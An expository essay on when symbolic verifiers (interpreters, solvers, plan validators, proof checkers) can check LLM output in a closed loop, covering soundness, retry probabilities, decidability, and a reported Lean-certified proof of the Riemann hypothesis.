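# When a symbolic verifier can ground a language model's output: the conditions for closed-loop checking

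## What is a closed loop between a language model and a symbolic verifier?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text and writes new text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A symbolic verifier is a program that applies fixed formal rules to something written in a formal language and returns a verdict without using a learned model's judgment. An LLM can attempt almost any request, but with no guarantee that its output is correct, while a verifier can check only what someone has formalized, but its verdict follows from the rules. In a *closed loop*, the model writes an *artifact* (a program, a plan, a proof, a schedule), the verifier checks it, and the result goes back to the model, which tries again until an artifact passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

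### Why the text alone is not enough

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, works through the prediction step on a toy model with a vocabulary of six tokens, the word-sized pieces a model builds text from. After "The quick brown", one component of the network adds to the score of "fox" and another adds to the score of "dog". The network sums all the scores and converts them into probabilities of 31.6 percent for "fox" and 14.5 percent for "dog", with the rest spread over the other tokens. A system that samples from this distribution will write "dog" about one time in seven. The most likely word happens to be the right one here, but Karpowicz points out that nothing in the calculation determines whether the continuation is true or supported by evidence.

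Full-size models work on the same principle. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes them as reconstructing a completion word by word, and *Operability as Structural Grounding* (Gasparro and Ciancarini) calls the product "statistically plausible but not necessarily true". Better training makes true sentences more likely, but it does not label them as true. A model can write "I am certain of this", but that sentence is sampled in the same way as the rest.

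Gasparro and Ciancarini claim that a language model stores facts and plausible guesses in the same parameters, so the two are indistinguishable when the model produces its output. An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence noticed that they also make a weaker claim, that a model cannot access the difference without outside probing, and advised them to keep to that one. If the weaker claim is right, the difference may well exist inside the network, but an external check is still worth having because the difference does not appear in the output.

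### Four kinds of verifier

The most familiar symbolic verifier is an interpreter, the program that runs code. The Python interpreter either executes a script or stops with an error message that usually points to a line. A script can run without an error and still produce the wrong output, so programmers add tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Gasparro and Ciancarini put a Python interpreter in the loop for a maze-solving task.

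A constraint solver takes variables and conditions on them, and searches for values that meet every condition. A user can make it a plain checker by fixing the values beforehand and testing whether the conditions hold, but often the solver finds the values itself. In Gasparro and Ciancarini's work on job-shop scheduling (fitting jobs onto machines over time), the model wrote the problem down as logical rules and the solver Clingo computed the schedule. The artifact there is the encoding, and a correct solver will solve it as written even if it misstates the problem.

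A plan validator checks a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions, such as the microwave door being open before someone puts a mug inside, and effects that change the state of the world. The validator steps through the plan, updates its record of the state, and flags any action whose preconditions aren't met. The validator in *SAGE* (2026), a system that plans tasks in a household simulator, is about 250 lines of hand-written rules. It doesn't call a language model, and its running time is proportional to the length of the plan.

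A proof checker checks mathematical proofs as the validator checks plans. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by its rules of inference. *ReasonOps* (2026) sketches an architecture built around such tools. One layer translates informal reasoning into a form that a prover can read, and a later layer checks it. If the check finds an inconsistency, the system regenerates proof steps or refines the constraints.

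### Coloring five vertices

Graph coloring is a compact example of the whole loop. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. To 3-color a graph is to give each vertex one of three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. If the vertices are exams, the colors are time slots, and an edge joins any two exams that share a student, then a coloring is a timetable without clashes. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, built such a loop around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and ran it on 100 random graphs of 10 to 17 vertices. A graph with five vertices is small enough to follow the loop by hand.

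The graph has five vertices, A, B, C, D and E, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D, C–E and D–E. The prompt lists the edges in words and asks for a coloring in red, green and blue. Suppose the model colors A red, B green, C blue, D red and E blue. The verifier goes through the edges one at a time and compares the colors at the two ends of each.

| Edge | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
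| A–B | red, green | red, green |
| A–C | red, blue | red, blue |
| B–C | green, blue | green, blue |
| B–D | green, red | green, red |
| C–D | blue, red | blue, red |
| C–E | blue, blue: fault | blue, green |
| D–E | not reached | red, green |

The verifier stops at the sixth edge because both ends are blue. The controller, the program that runs the loop, sends the model a new prompt containing the old answer and the fault, which is that C and E share an edge and are both blue. The model then proposes the same coloring with E changed to green. All seven comparisons succeed, and the loop ends.

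The second proposal could also have been wrong. The model might have turned C green instead, which clashes with B, and the loop would have repeated. A loop may never produce a correct coloring, and Stechly and colleagues stopped theirs after fifteen rounds of feedback. But if the verifier is correct, the loop will never accept a faulty coloring, however poor the model is.

Checking a coloring took at most seven comparisons. Finding one means choosing from 3⁵ = 243 assignments, since each of the five vertices can take three colors, and only six of those assignments are proper colorings. A, B and C all touch one another, so they need three different colors. D touches B and C, so it must match A, and E touches C and D, so it must match B. The six colorings are the six ways to assign three colors to A, B and C. A person can see this within a minute because the graph is small and densely connected.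 In general, a graph with *n* vertices has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges to check and 3ⁿ possible assignments. At 17 vertices, that is at most 136 comparisons against about 129 million assignments, and at 100 vertices, at most 4,950 against roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Good algorithms do far better than trying every assignment, but nobody knows one that is fast on all graphs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Coloring with three colors is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The gap between checking and finding applies to algorithms, such as the loop over the edges that checks a coloring. Kambhampati warns against concluding from this gap that a language model must judge solutions better than it produces them.

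### Terms for describing a check

The *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as correct. For the coloring, two clauses specify this completely: every vertex has exactly one of the three colors, and no edge has the same color at both ends. Everyday questions are harder to specify completely. *Specifications* (2024) takes the question "What is the tallest building west of the Mississippi River?" and suggests that the model generate a postcondition, a test that any answer must pass. Here the test is that the building's city is in the United States and its coordinates are west of the river. The second-tallest building also passes, so the postcondition is only a partial specification.

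A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it. The verifier that checks all seven edges is both. If the programmer forgets the edge D–E, the verifier will accept a coloring with A, D and E red, B green and C blue, even though D and E are adjacent. It is then unsound but still complete, because it accepts every proper coloring. If the programmer instead keeps all seven edges but adds a needless rule that A must be red, the verifier still accepts only proper colorings but rejects four of the six, so it is sound but incomplete. In a closed loop, an unsound verifier can let a wrong answer through, and an incomplete one can keep rejecting correct answers until the loop reaches its limit.

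A verifier for realistic code can fail to confirm correct programs and fail to identify incorrect ones. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) presents Astrogator, which checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. On 21 code-generation tasks, it confirmed correct code in 83 percent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 percent. The 17 percent of correct cases it failed to confirm measure its incompleteness. Its *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong artifacts that a verifier passes, was at most 8 percent in that test.

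A question is *decidable* if a single procedure answers it correctly for every input and always halts. Whether a given coloring of a graph is a proper 3-coloring is decidable, because a program can check each edge and then stop. A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. For example, a program can decide whether a graph has any 3-coloring by trying every assignment of colors, but on a graph of 100 vertices it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

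A question is *semi-decidable* if some procedure confirms every yes but may never return a no. For example, suppose the graph is infinite, one program prints its edges forever, and another gives the color of any vertex. The question is whether the coloring contains a clash. If it does, the loop over the edges eventually reaches the clash and halts. If it doesn't, the loop runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether the coloring is clean or the first clash is still to come. For some semi-decidable questions, computability theory rules out any better procedure.

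A verifier can also run forever on a decidable question if its programmer chose a bad procedure. In the logic programming language Prolog, one might define "Y is reachable from X" by the rule that some Z is reachable from X and an edge joins Z to Y. To apply the rule, the engine must first establish that something is reachable from X, so it applies the rule again, and this repeats without end, even on a graph with five vertices. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) gives this fault, called left recursion, as one of its reasons against using Prolog to verify plans when safety depends on a verdict in finite time.

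The last term, *certificate*, means evidence that makes a claim mechanically checkable. The accepted coloring is a certificate for the claim that the graph is 3-colorable, since anyone can check that each of the seven edges joins two different colors. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. The claim that a graph has *no* 3-coloring can be harder to certify. If we add an edge A–D, then A, B, C and D are all joined to one another, so three colors no longer suffice. Those four vertices are the certificate. But many graphs without a 3-coloring contain no such cluster, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that covers them all.

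### Grounded and true

People who build these loops often say that the verifier "grounds" the model's output. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count five meanings of the word in the literature and complain that writers often conflate them. Three uses matter for a verifier in a loop: a symbol's link to the world, an answer's support in evidence, and an artifact's conformity to a specification.

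In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a formal system could be linked to the world so that they mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would keep finding more characters, never the things they refer to. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs escape this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some do, particularly models fine-tuned with human feedback, because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that LLMs only circumvent the problem by relying on text written by people who had already connected the symbols to the world.

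A symbolic verifier does not help either side. Harnad defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules, based only on their shape. The loop over the edges does this when it compares the string "blue" with the string "blue", and it would work equally well if the strings stood for time slots or for nothing.

Karpowicz defines grounding as support in evidence. Someone outside the model authorizes a body of evidence *E*, such as a set of retrieved documents. *E*\* is the set of everything that follows from *E* by the permitted reasoning, and *K*(*r*) is the set of claims in a response *r*. The response is grounded when *K*(*r*) ⊆ *E*\*, that is, when every claim in it follows from the evidence. If the response makes finitely many claims and membership in *E*\* is decidable, a program can decide whether the response is grounded by testing each claim in turn, without establishing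 whether the claims are true.

Karpowicz illustrates a drawback of that last feature with a question about the capital of Australia. The evidence consists of documents about the country's population and largest cities, with nothing about its government. The model answers "Canberra", which is true but not grounded, because the model relied on what it had retained from training. Where that memory is wrong, answering the same way would produce a falsehood that the evidence supports no better. In the opposite case, a document states that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest gives a grounded but false answer, since the real value is near 70 °C.

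Floridi and colleagues similarly treat a hallucination as an unwarranted statement, not simply an untrue one. In one of their cases, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about writing Python code. They count the answer as a failure because the company's knowledge base does not support it.

From here on, an artifact is *grounded* when it meets a specification and a symbolic verifier has established that it does. Gasparro and Ciancarini propose "operability" as an account of when a loop can produce roughly this kind of grounding.

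For the five-vertex graph, conformity and truth coincide, because "This is a proper 3-coloring" is true exactly when all seven edges pass. An exam timetable can conform to the graph and still be wrong. Suppose one student takes both B and E but nobody recorded it, so the edge B–E is missing from the list. The verifier checks the listed edges correctly, but the coloring it accepts makes both exams green, so the student has two exams at the same time. With the missing edge added, every pair among B, C, D and E is connected, so no three-slot timetable exists.

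## Which conditions must the loop meet?

In the five-vertex example, a correct verifier stops the loop from accepting a faulty coloring, but it can't make the model find a proper one. Some of the conditions that researchers have proposed for such loops therefore concern whether an accepted artifact can be trusted, while others concern whether the loop will ever accept one.

### LLM-Modulo

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose LLM-Modulo, a general design for these loops that they developed for planning. They argue that LLMs can neither plan reliably nor check plans by themselves, but are good at guessing plausible plans.

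The loop starts with a problem description, which the user may expand with the model's help. The model generates a complete candidate plan, which a set of critics then checks. Many critics accept only a formal notation, so a translator, often the model itself, first converts the plan. *Hard* critics test correctness by checking whether each action's preconditions hold, whether the timing works, and whether the plan stays within its resources. *Soft* critics, which may be language models, evaluate qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences.

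If every hard critic approves, the system can return the plan. Otherwise, the critics send back reports, which can say only "No, try again" or name one or all of the faults. Some critics also suggest a repair. A controller combines the reports into the next prompt. It may pass them on in turn, summarize them, or word the prompt to steer the model toward a different kind of plan. The model then generates another plan.

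People stay out of this inner loop, partly because someone who keeps prompting the model until its answer looks right may be supplying that answer. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. People contribute outside the loop: experts help build the critics' rules once per domain, and users help complete the specification once per problem.

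The system is sound if its hard critics are sound, but it finds a solution only if the LLM generates one. Kambhampati and colleagues report that an LLM working with a plan validator solved 82 percent of problems within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. When the actions and objects were renamed, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, it solved about 10 percent. The validator applied the same rules in both versions, so every plan it passed was correct by those rules, but the LLM produced far fewer plausible candidates in the renamed version.

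A better guesser raises the success rate without any change to the critic. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with an external verifier, and the combination solved 98.2 percent of a harder set of Blocks World problems within seven rounds. The guarantee still came from the verifier, and it covers only what the verifier checks. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which implements LLM-Modulo on several domains, limits its guarantee to correctness according to the critics. *UPPAAi* (2026), which puts the model checker UPPAAL in a loop with an LLM, likewise says that such a loop is "only as strong as its critic".

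### The definition of operability

Gasparro and Ciancarini define operability as a property of a "model–mechanism–domain configuration", meaning a particular model joined to a particular checking mechanism for a particular kind of task. The model must be able to produce artifacts in the domain. The consequences of each artifact must return to the model's context in a closed loop. And the mechanism must meet three conditions:

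- *Executability*: an external oracle, their word for the verifier, evaluates the artifact deterministically and establishes whether it works.
- *Semantic persistence*: the artifact keeps its meaning from one round to the next, so that each correction builds on the previous state.
- *Interpretable feedback*: the oracle's output has a form that the model can act on, such as an error message, a test result or a violated constraint.

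In their notation, the model writes artifact α*ᵢ* in round *i* from a context *Cᵢ*, which holds the original prompt, all earlier artifacts and all earlier feedback. The verifier returns feedback *Fᵢ*, and the model writes α*ᵢ*₊₁ from *Cᵢ* ∪ {*Fᵢ*}. As written, the formula leaves out α*ᵢ*, so the model would learn that C and E are both blue without seeing the coloring it has to change. Their description of the context requires *Cᵢ*₊₁ = *Cᵢ* ∪ {α*ᵢ*, *Fᵢ*}, which is presumably what they intend.

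Feedback changes which continuations are likely, but it doesn't prevent the model from repeating a mistake. Their further claim that each *Fᵢ* acts as a hard constraint and forces convergence toward valid outputs therefore doesn't follow. In one of their scheduling trials, the model had specific feedback about overlapping jobs and still failed all three attempts to repair the encoding.

The verifier can come from four places. It can be native to the domain, as the Python interpreter is to programming. It can be an external tool, such as the solver Clingo. The model can write it during the task, for example as a set of tests, in which case someone has to check that the tests are good. Or, in principle, the model could do the checking internally, in its own extended reasoning. Gasparro and Ciancarini treat this as an open hypothesis and report that the models they tested didn't achieve it.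 But their executability condition requires an *external* oracle, so as written it rules out the internal case before any experiment. They would have to drop the word "external" to make the hypothesis testable.

They also separate operability from two looser ways of connecting a model to a program. In *tool use*, the program supplies information. The model queries a database for exams that share a student, but nothing checks the timetable it then writes. In *execute-and-check*, the model writes a timetable, the verifier finds a clash, and the process ends there. Only the closed loop returns the diagnosis to the model for another attempt at the same artifact. They call the result "epistemic appropriation", meaning that the consequences of the model's output become part of what it works from next.

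### Setups that lack a condition

An exam timetable shows what each condition excludes. If a panel of students, rather than a program, decides whether the timetable is "convenient", the same timetable could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so the setup lacks executability. An automated test that relies on an unreliable server has the same defect.

A deterministic verifier can still be unsound. If its programmer forgot the edge D–E, it gives the same wrong verdict every time. Gasparro and Ciancarini's requirement that the oracle "establishes" whether an artifact works could be read to include soundness, but they spell out only determinism. LLM-Modulo is clearer because it bases its whole guarantee on the soundness of the hard critics.

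Semantic persistence fails if the model describes the timetable in prose and a separate program translates that description into colors afresh each round. If "early" becomes red in one round and green in the next, a report about two green exams may lead the model to move the wrong one. Resampling, where the model starts again from the original prompt with no record of its failures, has no persistence at all.

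A model can't interpret feedback such as "fault 6" if it doesn't know how the edges are numbered. A bare "no" is a borderline case. The definition accepts test results as feedback, which seems to include a plain pass or fail, but the comparison with execute-and-check requires a diagnosis of what failed. LLM-Modulo allows either. Experiments are needed to determine how much the diagnosis helps.

The loop itself is missing when a script crashes and the error goes into a log that the model never sees.

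With a sound verifier, neither resampling nor a loop that returns only "fault 6" will accept a faulty timetable, but either may take longer to find a good one or never find it. Of the three conditions, only executability affects whether a passed check deserves trust, and then only if the verifier is sound as well as deterministic. Semantic persistence and interpretable feedback affect how soon, if ever, the loop succeeds.

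### What operability adds to LLM-Modulo

The journal's anonymous reviewer objected that Gasparro and Ciancarini give no criteria for deciding whether a setup meets the three conditions, and no way to measure how fully it meets them. The reviewer singled out semantic persistence, because Gasparro and Ciancarini never explain which meaning must survive in a given domain. The reviewer also pointed out that the loop has the same structure as LLM-Modulo, which the paper doesn't cite.

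In LLM-Modulo, the hard critic serves as the oracle, and the controller adds *Fᵢ* to *Cᵢ* by pooling critiques into the next prompt. But operability also covers an arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues chose to avoid, in which the model only writes down the problem and a solver computes the answer. They wanted the LLM to guess solutions so that the system wouldn't be limited by what a solver can express or how long it must search. They concede that where a suitable solver exists, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient. Gasparro and Ciancarini count both arrangements as operable, and Clingo acts as the solver in their scheduling experiment.

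Operability also makes persistence a separate condition, whereas LLM-Modulo leaves it implicit in the design of the prompt. This addition could be useful, but only if someone can measure persistence. For the translated timetable, one could translate the same prose several times and count how often the colors change. Executability is easier to measure. Running the verifier twice on each artifact tests determinism, and feeding it artifacts known to be wrong gives an estimate of its false acceptance rate. Gasparro and Ciancarini propose a measure only for the model's side, the share of first attempts that are valid in a given formal language. They expect trouble when this share is "well below" the roughly 80 percent they saw for Python, but "well below" is too vague to serve as a threshold.

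They also make the larger claim that the three conditions together produce a different epistemic relation from execute-and-check. As the reviewer noted, their experiments never compare a loop that meets all three conditions with execute-and-check.

### Feedback as a temporary weight change

Gasparro and Ciancarini explain why returned feedback should matter so much using a theorem from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). Training sets an LLM's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and reading a prompt doesn't change them. But according to the theorem, text in the prompt has the same effect as removing that text and slightly changing the weights.

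LLMs consist of stacked blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context, and a second network processes the result, beginning by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Leaving aside some complications that the full theorem handles, let *a* be the attention layer's output for the current token without the feedback, and *a*′ its output with the feedback. Define

Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

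Since *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖², multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), so (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. The changed weights therefore give the same output without the feedback as the original weights give with it.

For example, let *a* = (1, 0) and *a*′ = (1, 3), and let *W* double the first number and leave the second alone. With the feedback, the result is *Wa*′ = (2, 3). The only nonzero entry in Δ*W* is a 3 in the lower left corner, and applying *W* + Δ*W* to (1, 0) also gives (2, 3). In general, Δ*W* is a column times a row, which is the simplest kind of change to a matrix, called rank one.

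The theorem shows only that the two computations would give the same output; the computer never calculates Δ*W*. Because Δ*W* depends on the current token, no single adjustment to the weights reproduces the context's effect exactly. Δ*W* also disappears once the text is no longer in the prompt.

The formula applies whether or not the text is true, relevant or the result of a check. If the controller wrongly tells the model that A and B clash, the formula still gives a Δ*W* for that message. Dherin and colleagues state that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. They describe the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, but note that this form follows from simple algebra. They did not test LLMs reading error messages, and their evidence that the changes amount to useful learning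 comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implied changes closely resembled those of actual training.

Gasparro and Ciancarini rightly concede that the theorem settles "only that re-entry is consequential, not which re-entry grounds". It applies equally to retrieved documents and to a model's commentary on its own reasoning. Later in the same paper, though, they go too far when they cite it to call verified feedback "a genuine learning signal". The theorem gives an elegant description of how text in a prompt affects what comes next, an effect everyone already knew about. Only experiments can show whether a verifier's feedback makes the next artifact better.

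### Some chance of success

Renaming the blocks ruined the results even though the verifier and the loop stayed the same, so the model must also meet a condition. Gasparro and Ciancarini include it as a proviso, saying that the model must be able to produce artifacts it can repair.

Suppose each attempt passes a sound verifier with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is therefore

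1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If *p* is zero, this is zero for every *k*. If *p* is above zero, however small, this approaches 1 as *k* grows. The loop always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, starts over, so the expected number of attempts *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

A program that colors the five-vertex graph at random has *p* = 6/243, or about 2.5 percent. It needs 40.5 attempts on average and has a 31 percent chance of success within 15. Other values of *p* show how quickly the cost grows:

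| Chance per attempt | Expected attempts | Success within 15 | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.997% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 79% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 14% | 299 |

A low *p* is more harmful when the verifier is unsound. Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt is correct, and suppose the verifier passes every correct artifact and a share *f* of wrong ones. Each attempt ends the loop with a correct artifact with probability *p*, and with a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted artifacts that are correct is therefore *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *f* = 0.08, the upper limit for Astrogator in its test, 93 percent of accepted artifacts are correct if the model is right half the time, but only 11 percent are if it is right once in a hundred attempts. Retrying until something passes also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong artifact.

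### Four stages and the 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, extend the calculation to software verification, which they model as four successive stages: the LLM writes code, the code compiles, the system finds loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and a solver completes the correctness proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system repeats each stage until it succeeds before moving to the next.

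Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or 8 when δ = 0.5. Dantas and colleagues present the figure as a ceiling for planning budgets, but under their assumptions it is the exact average. With δ = 0.5, 36 percent of runs (93 in 256) need more than eight attempts, because their first eight contain at most three successes.

Two other formulas in the paper are wrong. One gives the exact average number of attempts as 4/δ − 3, which would mean that a model that never fails clears four stages in one attempt. The other says that the chance of needing more than *k* attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)*ᵏ*. At δ = 0.5 the paper's constant is no more than 8, so the chance of needing more than 16 attempts should be at most about 0.01 percent. The actual chance is about 1 percent. The formula's limit is too low because it ignores the many ways in which up to three successes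 can fall among the sixteen attempts. The paper's simulation also contradicts the formula, with a 99th percentile of 17 attempts.

That simulation is the paper's evidence for the bound. It consists of 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. In each trial, a program added up four random waiting times drawn from the distribution that the model assumes. At δ = 0.5, the total averaged 8.012. The simulation took about a tenth of a second of processor time and involved no LLM. It confirms that four averages of 1/δ add up to 4/δ, but it cannot show that LLMs behave this way. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

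The average number of attempts depends heavily on where the system goes after a failure and on how much the stages differ in difficulty. If the proof fails because the code is wrong, retrying the proof won't help, and the system has to return to an earlier stage. In the extreme case where every failure returns it to the first stage, the average at δ = 0.5 rises from 8 attempts to 30. The stages may also differ in difficulty. With success rates of 0.9 for three stages and 0.1 for the fourth, the average is 13.3 attempts, but the formula gives only 5.7 when applied to the mean success rate of 0.7.

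The assumption that δ stays constant between attempts also looks doubtful. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave several models up to four rounds of repair on programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solved one problem on its fourth attempt after failing the first three, but failed another on all five. Some problems were not solved by any model.

A constant chance above zero could fit the problem that Llama solved on its fourth attempt, but it poorly describes problems that no model solves. Averaging over both kinds is misleading. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.5, and the formula predicts 97 percent success within five attempts, but the true rate stays at 50 percent however long the loop runs.

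Studies of debugging also find that later attempts achieve less. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models the effectiveness of successive attempts as exponential decay. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that this curve closely fits the results of three models. A version of GPT-4 had almost stopped improving by the third attempt, while a smaller Qwen model kept improving through the fifth. Part of the decline may be a selection effect, since the easy problems are solved first.

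For a single problem, let *pᵢ* be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₖ*). Unless some attempt is certain to succeed, this chance approaches 1 only if the sum of the *pᵢ* grows without limit. A positive chance on every attempt is not enough. If the chance starts at 0.5 and halves with each attempt, the loop has only a 71 percent chance of ever succeeding.

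Useful feedback should raise the *pᵢ*, and a context full of failed attempts may lower them. The 4/δ model includes neither effect because it treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones. Dantas and colleagues recognize that δ may drift, and suggest monitoring it and clearing the context when δ falls below 0.3. Clearing the context would also discard the record of earlier artifacts and corrections, which semantic persistence is supposed to preserve.

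## Why must the check be decidable, and what exactly has to be decided?

Gasparro and Ciancarini ask for a verifier that evaluates artifacts deterministically. That condition is too weak, because a deterministic program can still run forever. The obvious fix, asking for a domain with a "decidable ground truth", conflates three different requirements.

"Decidable" can mean that a single procedure answers every question in the domain. Arithmetic is not decidable in this sense, because no program can determine whether an arbitrary statement about whole numbers is true. The word can also mean that a program can check the particular artifact it is given, as when it checks an arithmetic proof written out in full. Or it can mean only that the question has a correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Every statement about whole numbers is true or false, but "this exam timetable is convenient"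 may have no answer that all competent judges would accept.

A closed loop has to check artifacts, but it doesn't need a decision procedure for the whole domain. Proof checkers, for example, work well in a domain that has no such procedure.

Decidability applies only to families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

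### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide whether programs halt. Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the text of any program P and any input *x*, H would always stop and report correctly whether P halts on *x*. H could then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of P and runs H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that P halts, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports D will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so H can't exist.

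Halting is still semi-decidable, since running P on *x* will eventually confirm that it halts if it does. A real computer has finite memory, so an endless loop can be detected when the machine repeats an earlier state. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so detecting a repeat could take too long to be practical.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide for all programs whether they have such a property.

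For example, no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it returns a proper 3-coloring for every graph that has one. Some program G has this property, since it can try every assignment of colors. For any program P and input *x*, we can write a program Q that runs P on *x*, discards the result, and then runs G on Q's input graph. Q has the property if P halts on *x*, but if P runs forever, Q never returns a coloring. A verifier that could always decide whether Q has the property could therefore decide whether any program P halts on any input *x*, which is impossible.

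So no verifier can take arbitrary programs and correctly decide which ones are good at coloring graphs. But a loop over the edges can check any particular coloring that Q returns. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a verifier that decides many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest, or restricting programs to a language in which endless loops can't be written.

### How a certificate gets around undecidability

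Arithmetic is undecidable because statements about numbers can describe computations. If a program halts, the complete record of its run is a finite text, which one can encode as a single number. "P halts on *x*" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a complete run of P on *x*". A procedure that decided every statement of arithmetic would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

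A formal proof is a finite list of steps, which the checker goes through much as the coloring verifier goes through the edges. Finding that list is open-ended, but it is finished before the check begins. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that bugs in the search therefore don't matter if a small kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, accepts the result. A mathematician, a heuristic or a language model can do the search.

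Without a supplied proof, whether a statement S is provable is only semi-decidable. A program can generate all possible texts in order of length and check whether each one proves S, but it will never stop if S has no proof. Any fixed set of true axioms that a program can recognize also leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable, which is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the axioms proved every such truth, a program could search for proofs of S and "not S" side by side and would always find one, so arithmetic would be decidable, which it is not. A loop that tries to prove one of the unprovable truths from those axioms will never succeed, however good the model and the verifier are.

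Programmers can use the same method for halting. Vergo (2025), in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, asked the Lean community's forum that question, guessing that Lean must solve the halting problem to accept recursive definitions. Mario Carneiro, a logician who studies Lean's foundations, replied that it doesn't. Lean recognizes some definitions as terminating and rejects the others until the user provides a proof that they terminate, which Lean can check without an infinite search.

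### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

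The certification rests on four findings. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Programs established the last three findings, so only the first depends on human judgment about mathematics.

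*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the individual checks on the proof, which exports to a file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the file after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads to accept about 1.47 million definitions and theorems. An audit found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an added axiom could make any statement provable. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks on University of Waterloo servers, which also finished without errors.

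A program checked this proof in minutes, after mathematicians had looked for one since 1859. Checking it didn't require anyone to understand it. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still left the central inequality unproved.

### Undecidability inside Lean's kernel

To check a step, Lean's kernel sometimes has to confirm that two expressions are equal by definition. It does this by unfolding definitions and computing, as when it reduces 2 + 2 to 4. Under Lean's full rules, this *definitional equality* is undecidable. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) concludes that any Lean checker that always halts must be incomplete.

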